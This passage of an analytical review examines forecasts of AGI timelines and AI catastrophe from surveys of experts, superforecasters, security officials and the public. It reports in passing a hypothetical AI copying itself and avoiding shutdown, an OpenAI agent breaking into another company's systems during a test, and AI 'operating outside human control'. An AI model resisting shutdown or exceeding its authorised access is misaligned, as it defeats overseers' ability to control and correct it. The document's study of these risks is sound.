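The Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. However, one commenter on the results noticed that the concerned group's own summary began with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. The omission matters because, as with Carlsmith's chain, a person's estimate of the risk depends heavily on whether they think disaster or safety requires many conditions to be met.

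The project had few participants, and the Institute picked people who already disagreed strongly. It found the concerned experts through the project's funder and the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. The participants' failure to close it is more informative, because they had much more time and help than most people who argue about AI.

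### Which cruxes explained the gap

No question that would be settled by 2030 explained much of the disagreement. One of the questions that explained the most was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The Institute calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair by about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

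Such figures are low partly because each person's possible new forecasts have to average out to their present one. If two people agree on the chance of an event, neither can therefore expect its outcome to bring their forecasts closer on average. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if they also disagree about how likely the event is.

Here is an invented pair for whom the METR question would be an excellent crux:

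| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does | 24% | 0.4% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does not | 4% | 0.025% |
| **Risk now** | **20%** | **0.1%** |

The gap between them is now 19.9 points. It would grow to 23.6 if METR found the abilities and shrink to about 4 if it did not. An outsider who gave the finding a 50% chance would expect a gap of about 13.8 points, 31% smaller than the current one. The actual participants did not find a reduction close to that size.

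The skeptics and the concerned group also wanted different evidence. The questions whose answers would most change the skeptics' forecasts were about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group's were about progress in making AI do what people intend. Neither group expected to learn much from near-term economic effects. Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people take their views on AI risk partly from those around them.

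The groups were much closer on questions about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

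The disagreement was mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives: how soon it would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

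LEAP's formula would understate this dispute. A forecast that gives a yes-or-no event probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p). If one person gives a catastrophe a 0.12% chance and another gives it 20%, disagreement makes up only 11% of the total variance, even though the second estimate is 167 times the first. Almost all the rest is the second person's uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen. For rare disasters, the individual probabilities tell a reader more than a variance share does.

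### More recent risk forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) suggests that superforecasters do not dismiss the risks of AI in general. In LEAP forecasts from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

LEAP also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's forecast depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

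| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some disagreement about risk may therefore come from disagreement about timelines. Two experts could agree with every number in the table and still give different overall risks, because one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress. This does not contradict the adversarial collaboration, because even the most pessimistic figure in the table would have left its two groups far apart.

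People who work on preventing such catastrophes give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only conference. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some respondents thought extinction fairly unlikely and put most of their probability on disempowerment. Others did not count disempowerment if human values still shaped the future.

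Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. They defined AGI as AI able to take over more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those jobs include a lot of physical work, so the definition does not explain why they expected AGI so much earlier than LEAP's experts. Selection explains at least part of the gap, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of AI safety and would be unlikely to be invited. This makes the survey poor evidence of what AI experts believe, although it is good evidence of this community's views.

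Half of the 59 respondents gave a year between 2031 and 2036. That five-year range measures how much their central forecasts differed, not how unsure each respondent was. A month earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster with short timelines, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, a range of 168 years. His forecast was specifically for superintelligence, so the two ranges are not directly comparable, but forecasters can give similar medians while each remains very unsure.

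### Whether the ranges were wide enough

Two invented forecasters, Jo and Kit, both give a median forecast of 40% for an AI system's score on a test. Jo's 80% range is 35% to 45%, and Kit's is 20% to 75%. The system scores 70%. Both medians were 30 points too low, but only Jo's range missed the score. It would take many forecasts to tell whether Jo's ranges are too narrow, because even well-calibrated 80% ranges miss one time in five.

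Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. They were mostly followers of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Some also gave 80% ranges:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
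| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On FrontierMath, the group's median forecast was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the individual ranges missed the actual result. On SWE-Bench, the median was seven points too high, but most forecasters had allowed for a lower score. An accurate group median therefore does not show that the individual forecasters judged their own uncertainty well.

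The median revenue forecast was too low, mainly because revenue grew faster than people expected, and 42% of the ranges were too narrow to allow for that growth. Many people assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.8-fold. The survey also gave people a starting figure that was already months out of date, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

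Across the seven questions that Epoch AI scored this way, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. But there were only seven outcomes, and fewer than four in ten of the people who answered each question gave a usable range. Those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores have done worse. In summer 2025, its median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026, passing the 2030 forecasts of about three-quarters of the panel more than four years early.

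The same thing happened within weeks on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert forecast a record score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving 5 of only 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. Forecasters should have given wide ranges for a measure that can jump so much, but the published medians do not show whether they did.

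The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability, as measured by METR. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, published his own results in October 2026. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as inside his ranges, though some of those were for dates that had not yet arrived. In the other two, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible median for someone who thinks the two trends are equally likely, but his range should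 also have included the faster trend, and on FrontierMath it did not.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these problems in September 2026. LEAP's median expert had given this a 20% chance by the end of 2030, and Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. A single event doesn't refute either probability, since events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. The researchers' median date is harder to defend because it was almost three decades too late.

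These misses are correlated because faster general progress in AI raises scores in mathematics and programming together. A forecaster who didn't allow for it would miss on all of them. Ten forecasts that were too low for the same reason are much weaker evidence of bad judgment than ten separate mistakes. They are still good evidence that ranges for AI progress should extend further on the fast side, especially since the Institute had found the same kind of underestimate on three older benchmarks.

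It is less clear how far benchmark results should move forecasts of AGI. Someone may expect AGI late because they think benchmark scores are a poor measure of how well AI does real work, and they would have no reason to change their date when the scores rise. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

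The case for changing risk forecasts is even weaker. According to Todd, superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, which is a reason to trust their timelines less. But the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI this century. Their risk estimates were low because they doubted that such AI would kill everyone, which no benchmark has tested.

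## How policy professionals understand and use AI forecasts

Officials have to make decisions while experts disagree about AI timelines and risks, but researchers have rarely asked officials how they interpret the forecasts. The best direct evidence comes from two American surveys in 2026, one of national security professionals and one of foreign policy experts. Respondents reported what they expect from AI, but the researchers did not observe how anyone used forecasts to make decisions.

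### National security professionals on AGI

From April to July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people with expertise in US national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included retired generals, diplomats and former White House staff. The Institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' recommendations, and offered $150 for completing the questionnaire.

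It defined "AGI-like" systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems (artificial superintelligence) as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all of them.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 80% said by 2035 |
| When will AI move from AGI-like to ASI-like? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| Will reliable warning signs come before an AGI-like system? | 39% confident, 39% skeptical, 5% very confident |
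| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half of answers 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said below 1% |

The Institute asked for a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile for each date, which few surveys of this audience do. About one in six respondents gave the three years in an impossible order. Two reversed them exactly, and another 17 gave some other impossible order, such as a 10th percentile later than the median. The Institute reordered the reversed answers. For the other 17, it discarded the 10th and 90th percentiles but kept the median, although someone who misunderstood those two percentiles may have misunderstood the median too.

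Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the dates as close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about "weakly general" AI. But LEAP's experts, who answered at about the same time, gave a median of 2050, even assuming AGI arrives this century. LEAP's definition has a cost limit and sets a higher standard of skill, which may explain some of the gap.

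Selection bias may explain more of it. The Institute acknowledges that its sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Its partner in the project, the Future of Life Institute, hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Officials who think AI is overhyped had less reason to take part, though this does not show that anybody influenced the answers.

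### Estimated risk and acceptable risk

The answers about losing control varied widely, perhaps partly because of the wording. "Operates outside human control" could mean one AI agent that briefly escapes its test environment, or machines that nobody can ever switch off. Days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems during a test. Someone with the weaker meaning in mind could reasonably say that AI had already operated outside human control.

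Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said at its launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). This overstated the result. The median answer was 33%, so the typical respondent thought this would probably not happen.

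The Institute also asked what probability of catastrophe would outweigh the benefits of leading in AI. Among respondents, 35% put it below 1%, 26% put it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a probability.

The report says that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit, but this counts only the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it in a lower one. The 34 people at or above their limit make up 31% of the whole sample. A chart heading in the report wrongly says that most experts place the risk above their limit. Even among the 56, only 45% did.

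Still, asking both questions was a good idea. If two people both think the risk is 3%, one who accepts up to 5% can support a policy that the other, who accepts only 1%, opposes. A survey that asked only about the risk would record the same answer from both.

### Weak expertise and reliance on vendors

When the Institute asked about the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI, many respondents wrote about a shortage of technical skill. They said senior officials lack the knowledge to judge AI systems and that the government has no independent way to test them. Officials therefore depend on the companies that sell the systems. One respondent warned that this allows companies to shape policy for profit, and another complained that AI companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in security work.

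Respondents disagreed about whether this ignorance leads officials to underestimate or overestimate AI. Many thought the community underestimates how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others thought leaders overestimate current systems and underestimate how hard it is to build them into military equipment. The same official may make both mistakes, expecting too much of this year's products and underestimating those three years away.

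These comments are weaker evidence than a test of what officials know. The question assumed a gap existed, and 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were mostly specialists describing less specialised colleagues. But if the respondents are right, officials have trouble checking forecasts as well as products. When the head of an AI company predicts AGI in two years, an official who relies on that company to explain what its models can do has little independent evidence for judging the prediction.

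### Foreign policy experts on 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, surveyed a different group about power and governance. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal present 362 responses from April to June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. CFR recruited respondents from its own membership and from partner institutes around the world. Only 12% of those who named their sector worked for a national government, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Most (73%) considered themselves familiar with international relations, but only 39% with technical developments in AI.

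The survey asked respondents how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, not when AGI would arrive. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100, where one end meant two or three actors and the other meant dozens. The answers formed two clusters, with 46% on the side of fewer actors and 54% on the side of more. Only 10% of all answers were between 40 and 60.

In the full results, Brandt and Segal offer two possible explanations. Respondents may disagree about whether AI will keep improving mainly through more computing power, which few can afford, or they may understand "diffusion" differently. Their shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, gives only the first explanation, describing two incompatible views of how AI will develop. This disagreement is probably part of the answer, but the survey cannot separate the two explanations.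 It also cannot rule out a third, that some respondents used the slider to show how sure they were. Someone who was 90% sure that three actors would lead might have chosen 10 instead of 0.

The balance between the clusters depends on the respondents' ages. Of respondents aged 65 and over, 32% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. If CFR had surveyed only the two younger groups, about 57% would have expected concentration, reversing the overall majority.

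CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* asked respondents to rate their confidence after each slider, from "not confident" to "extremely confident". The rating can show that a respondent is unsure, but not which other outcomes they consider possible.

### How often officials talk about AGI, and what they mean

Even less is known about what officials mean by AGI. In late 2023, Husan Chahal, a researcher at OpenAI, was studying views of AI risk among officials in seven countries that matter to the supply of computer chips: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Netherlands. OpenAI does not seem to have published the results, but one conversation is public in *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

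Chahal had started with policy documents and found that only those from the UK officially discussed long-term existential risks, so the team decided to ask officials in every country the same questions. Chahal said that AGI came up in officials' work "with varying frequency". Some officials defined it as AI that helps people with a range of tasks and is not an entity in itself, while others defined it as a general-purpose intelligence comparable to a human being.

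Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, discussed such subjects almost daily. Tang thought GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had already crossed the AGI threshold, so the term no longer made sense as a threshold. Tang preferred to treat general intelligence as a spectrum, like a child's development from birth to 18. But Tang admitted to being an unusual policymaker, with a background in technology and friends in the AI laboratories.

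One minister's answers and an interviewer's summary cannot show how common any definition is. Chahal also worked for a company with a strong interest in how governments see AGI. The difference between the two definitions matters for policy because an official who thinks of AGI as an assistant will probably worry about jobs and misuse before worrying about control.

Several of the American security professionals rejected the term "AGI" as a basis for policy, and some accused companies of changing its definition to attract investment. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) describes a policy conference where participants criticised the "AGI race" between the United States and China because nobody had made clear what would count as winning.

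### What an official needs from a forecast

An official often needs to know only whether a probability is high enough to justify acting. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrives by the end of 2039, but is useless otherwise. It is worth the money if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. LEAP's medians imply a chance of about 20%, and the typical security professional's forecast implies more than 50%. Both forecasts support the programme, even though the two groups' median dates are 18 years apart. If the programme cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and only the security professional's forecast would support it.

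Officials also have to estimate the damage and how much of it the programme would prevent, which may be harder than estimating the probability. They therefore need forecasts that show what a policy would change. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

CFR's survey listed seven events, such as a government taking over a leading AI laboratory, and asked respondents how much each would change their forecasts if it happened within three years. More than 60% thought a government takeover would concentrate the most advanced AI in fewer hands, and more than 70% thought a serious accident would make international governance more coherent. The shorter article cites the second result to call an accident the "most likely trigger for change", but the survey did not ask how likely an accident was or which event was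 most likely to trigger change.

Even a careful conditional forecast may not show the effect of a choice. More than 70% of CFR's respondents expected a binding treaty to make governance more coherent, but this is almost true by definition, because the coherent end of the scale meant common rules with enforcement. Countries might also sign a strong treaty only after a frightening accident, so a forecaster who imagines a world with a treaty may be imagining one in which the accident has happened too. Officials who want to know what a treaty would achieve should ask what would happen if governments signed one under present conditions.

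Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to make clear whether they disagree about facts, models of the world or values, since each calls for a different response. If experts disagree about a fact, such as how much AI already speeds up research inside the laboratories, the government can pay for better measurements. A dispute about models, such as whether computing power will keep driving progress, may last for years, so officials may have to plan for both answers. Officials cannot leave it to forecasters to decide how much risk to accept in return for leadership in AI, because that is a question of values.

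### Forecasts as scenarios

The review mainly advises treating AGI forecasts as military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation, and then work out what they would do, without waiting for everybody to agree on the probability. Sarma and colleagues add that agencies should decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI finishing software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

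A 2026 briefing paper from the World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive keeps delaying action, and that the task is to prepare for AGI rather than predict its date. Policymakers at a 2025 forum in the US Capitol discussed "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking however AI develops, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, reports that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, has tried out scenarios with about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives.

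This is good advice for an official who would otherwise wait for experts to agree, but someone still needs probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible. An agency with ten scenarios and enough staff to prepare for three must also rank them. Rough forecasts are enough for that, since a scenario with a 20% chance deserves more attention than an equally harmful one with a 0.1% chance.

The triggers raise a harder problem, because AI companies hold much of the evidence. They know best how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not want to measure or share this if its competitors do not. A government that cannot test AI systems itself would be relying on the companies to tell it when a trigger has been met. The plan also assumes that a warning will come in time, which 39% of the American security professionals doubted.

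Participants in a scenario exercise can also give conflicting advice if they imagine different technologies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran for policymakers. Participants who thought that the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Organisers should ask participants early on what they think AGI can do, so that no one mistakes a disagreement about the technology for one about policy.

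### Whether policymakers expect AGI sooner than researchers do

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (March 2025), Salvaggio asks why policymakers act as if AGI is close when most researchers think otherwise. One of the main examples is an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed the coming of AGI. Salvaggio argues that such conversations create an illusion of consensus around a disputed term.

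In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by two scholars at Georgetown University, suggests that such views spread because policy leaders have often deferred to AI experts, an overlapping group of computer scientists, technology executives and think tank researchers.

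Salvaggio's contrast was stronger in March 2025 than it is now. In the latest large survey available then, AI researchers had forecast HLMI for 2047. In October 2026, two-thirds of the AI researchers in the Cybernews poll expected AGI by late 2031, so their median was slightly earlier than the American security professionals' 2032. Both surveys used fairly undemanding definitions of AGI, but neither had a representative sample. LEAP also found that an expert's profession is a poor guide to their forecast, which is further evidence against a large gap between the two groups.

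There is therefore no good evidence that policy professionals in general now expect AGI sooner than researchers do. It is also unclear whether they act as if AGI is close. The American security professionals mostly complained that their colleagues were too slow to react. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) describes the arrival of AGI between 2030 and 2040 as plausible and concludes that European governments are unprepared for it.

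A government can also act early without believing that AGI is close. If it gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, it can sensibly prepare for it, just as it prepares for a war it does not expect. Salvaggio's concern about priorities still applies, because money and attention given to AGI are not available for public health or the climate. That concern could be valid even if AGI is close.

It is a problem when officials present a short timeline as settled. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, as quoted by Negele and colleagues. She gave no probability. She also did not define human reasoning, so whether she was right about 2026 depends on the definition used.

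## How the public's expectations compare with those of experts

The public and people who work with AI mostly agree about what AI can do today but disagree about what it will do in a few years. In most surveys where both groups answer the same questions, the public expects less of AI. This can mean that the public expects a development later, thinks it less likely, or is less sure about it, and few surveys include enough questions to distinguish between these.

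### Americans and Anthropic's staff

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff and, through the polling company Morning Consult, 10,980 US adults, asking both groups mostly the same questions. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The easiest task was writing routine emails, and the hardest was making a Nobel-level discovery. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* says that staff expect AI "to make" such a discovery, which presents a belief about what AI will be able to do as a forecast of what it will do.

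The two groups' views were much closer on what AI can already do. About a quarter of each thought that it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the surveys. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the adults.

TecnoAndroid argues that access to better models cannot explain the gap, because staff would then also rate AI's current abilities more highly. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the explanation, but staff also see how quickly each model improves on the last, which should affect their forecasts more than their view of the present. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that Anthropic's researchers attribute the gap to different experience of AI.

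Some results fit that explanation. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. The figure for Anthropic's staff was 96%. However, people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to start using it, or to apply for a job at an AI company. Anthropic's staff also work for a business whose value depends on what investors expect of AI.

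Anthropic staff expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that fills 75% of their working hours, while US workers expected 28%. The two groups do different jobs, and few people at Anthropic drive trucks or care for patients. But Americans who work in computing, engineering or science and regularly use AI still expected only 40% on average, so the type of work explains only part of the gap.

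Experts and the public reasoned similarly about the consequences of automation but differed in how much automation they expected. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that this link was about equally strong in each.

The 39% and 91% are the shares of people who expect the discovery, not the probabilities they give it. If everyone in one group gave it a 45% chance and everyone in another gave it 55%, a survey could find that 0% of the first group and 100% of the second expected it. The probabilities given by Anthropic's staff and the public probably differ by more than ten percentage points, but the 52-point gap between the shares does not show that they differ by that much.

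### Near and distant forecasts in LEAP

LEAP asks for forecasts with numbers, so its results are easier to interpret. In April and May 2026, its experts, its superforecasters and a sample of the public forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
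|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI manages eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about 2026, but the public expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did and nine years later than the superforecasters did.

The public's forecast for the end of the year is hard to reconcile with the year it named for AI managing eight-hour tasks. When the survey began, AI could manage tasks of 1.5 hours, so a forecast of 3 hours by the end of the year meant adding 1.5 hours in about eight months. At that steady pace, AI would reach eight hours in spring 2029. The same calculation gives autumn 2028 for the experts and summer 2028 for the superforecasters, and these dates are much closer to the years those groups named than spring 2029 is to the public's.

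The public may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. People may also have answered each question separately, without noticing that the two were related. Or the two medians may come from different people.

The gap has grown on a broader question, about how much AI will matter by 2040. LEAP uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. People spread their probability over the levels, which gives each person an average. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the group averages changed as follows:

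| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The distance between the public and the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their minds. The public may have paid less attention to the year's advances or doubted that better software would change society as much as electricity did.

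The public was also less hopeful about AI's effects, with 42.0% expecting it to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. But about two-thirds of the public and a similar share of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming personal relationships.

### Forecasts for the economy

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, the median member of the public expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, as did the median economist, AI expert and superforecaster. Official and private forecasters usually assume 2.0% for the medium term. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

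The groups also had similar views on how fast AI would improve by 2030. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario a 45% chance, and the other groups gave it 38% to 41%. Karger and colleagues report that economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Individual estimates varied much more, and a few members of the public put the chance of rapid progress at about 50% or higher.

Economists' forecasts varied widely too. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* charts their forecasts of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050. The median was 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, the 10th and 90th percentiles were 45.5% and 61.0%, a range almost four times as wide as the difference between the two medians. A member of the public could therefore differ from the median economist by several points and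 still hold a view that is common among economists.

Experts and the public made similar economic forecasts but differed in the policies they supported. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The difference may reflect disagreement about how much protection workers should have from economic change.

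The public seems more optimistic in Anthropic's surveys. Anthropic's researchers calculated from the August 2026 answers that the median US adult's beliefs implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, more than twice the figure the public gave Karger and colleagues. The median Anthropic staff member's beliefs implied 17.1%.

Much of this difference comes from the method. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Anthropic asked people about the parts of a forecast, including what AI will be able to do, how widely employers will adopt it, how much time it will save and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. An economic model then turned each person's answers into a growth rate. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap between adults and staff.

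The respondents were not asked whether 5.4% growth sounded plausible. The US economy has rarely grown that fast, and many respondents might have changed an answer if they had seen the result. As with Carlsmith's chain, asking people for the total as well as the parts would show whether their answers conflict. The 5.4% is better described as the output of Anthropic's model, with the public's beliefs as inputs, than as a forecast by the public.

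### Risk and benefit in 71 scenarios

People can also agree on what AI will do and disagree on whether they want it. To study this, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, compared 1,110 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. They wrote 71 short scenarios about AI, such as that it "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales:

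- **Likelihood.** Whether it will happen in the next ten years.
- **Risk.** How risky it would be for the person answering.
- **Benefit.** How useful it would be.
- **Value.** Whether it would be good or bad overall.

On average, experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt more positive about them. The evidence for any single scenario is weaker than for the average across all of them, because only about 25 experts rated each one, compared with about 235 members of the public.

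Brauner and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method, to work out how far people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their ratings of overall value. In simplified form, the equation is:

value = constant + b × benefit − r × risk

The weights b and r measure how much the value rating changes when benefit or risk rises by one point and the other stays the same. Risk weighed half as much as benefit for the public and a third as much for the experts.

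Suppose b, the weight on benefit, is 0.6 for both groups. This number is invented, but with the ratios from the study it makes r, the weight on risk, 0.3 for the public and 0.2 for the experts. If a new version of a technology scores one point higher on benefit and two points higher on risk, the public's rating of its value does not change (0.6 − 0.6 = 0), while the experts' rating rises by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). The two groups would disagree about whether the new version was an improvement, even though they agreed on its risks and benefits.

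Giving the public more information about risks might not remove the public's disagreement with experts, because part of it comes from how much risk people will accept in return for a benefit. Experts have no special authority on that question.

However, the regression does not show that people first judge risks and benefits and then add them up. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI in warfare may rate it as risky and useless because of that dislike. This could explain why, as Brauner and colleagues note, people generally see useful technologies as safer.

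The comparison also depends on which risk question is used. The team asked about risk to society as well as personal risk, but dropped the societal ratings because they closely tracked the personal ones. An academic with a secure job could still rate the personal risk as low while thinking that AI threatens many other people's jobs.

None of the scales measured how sure people were. A rating near the middle, like an answer of 50%, could be an estimate or a sign of having no idea. The six-point scale has no middle point, so a person who was completely unsure had to lean one way. A higher average from the experts shows they leaned further towards "will happen", but the reason could be slightly higher probabilities, greater confidence or a habit of using the ends of the scale.

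### Six developments in Sweden

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza's *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults about six possible developments between June and October 2024. Of the 4,046 people invited, 1,026 completed the survey online or on paper. For each development, they first said whether AI would lead to it, and those who said yes then chose the period in which they expected it to happen.

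| Development | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Will not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| Major rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
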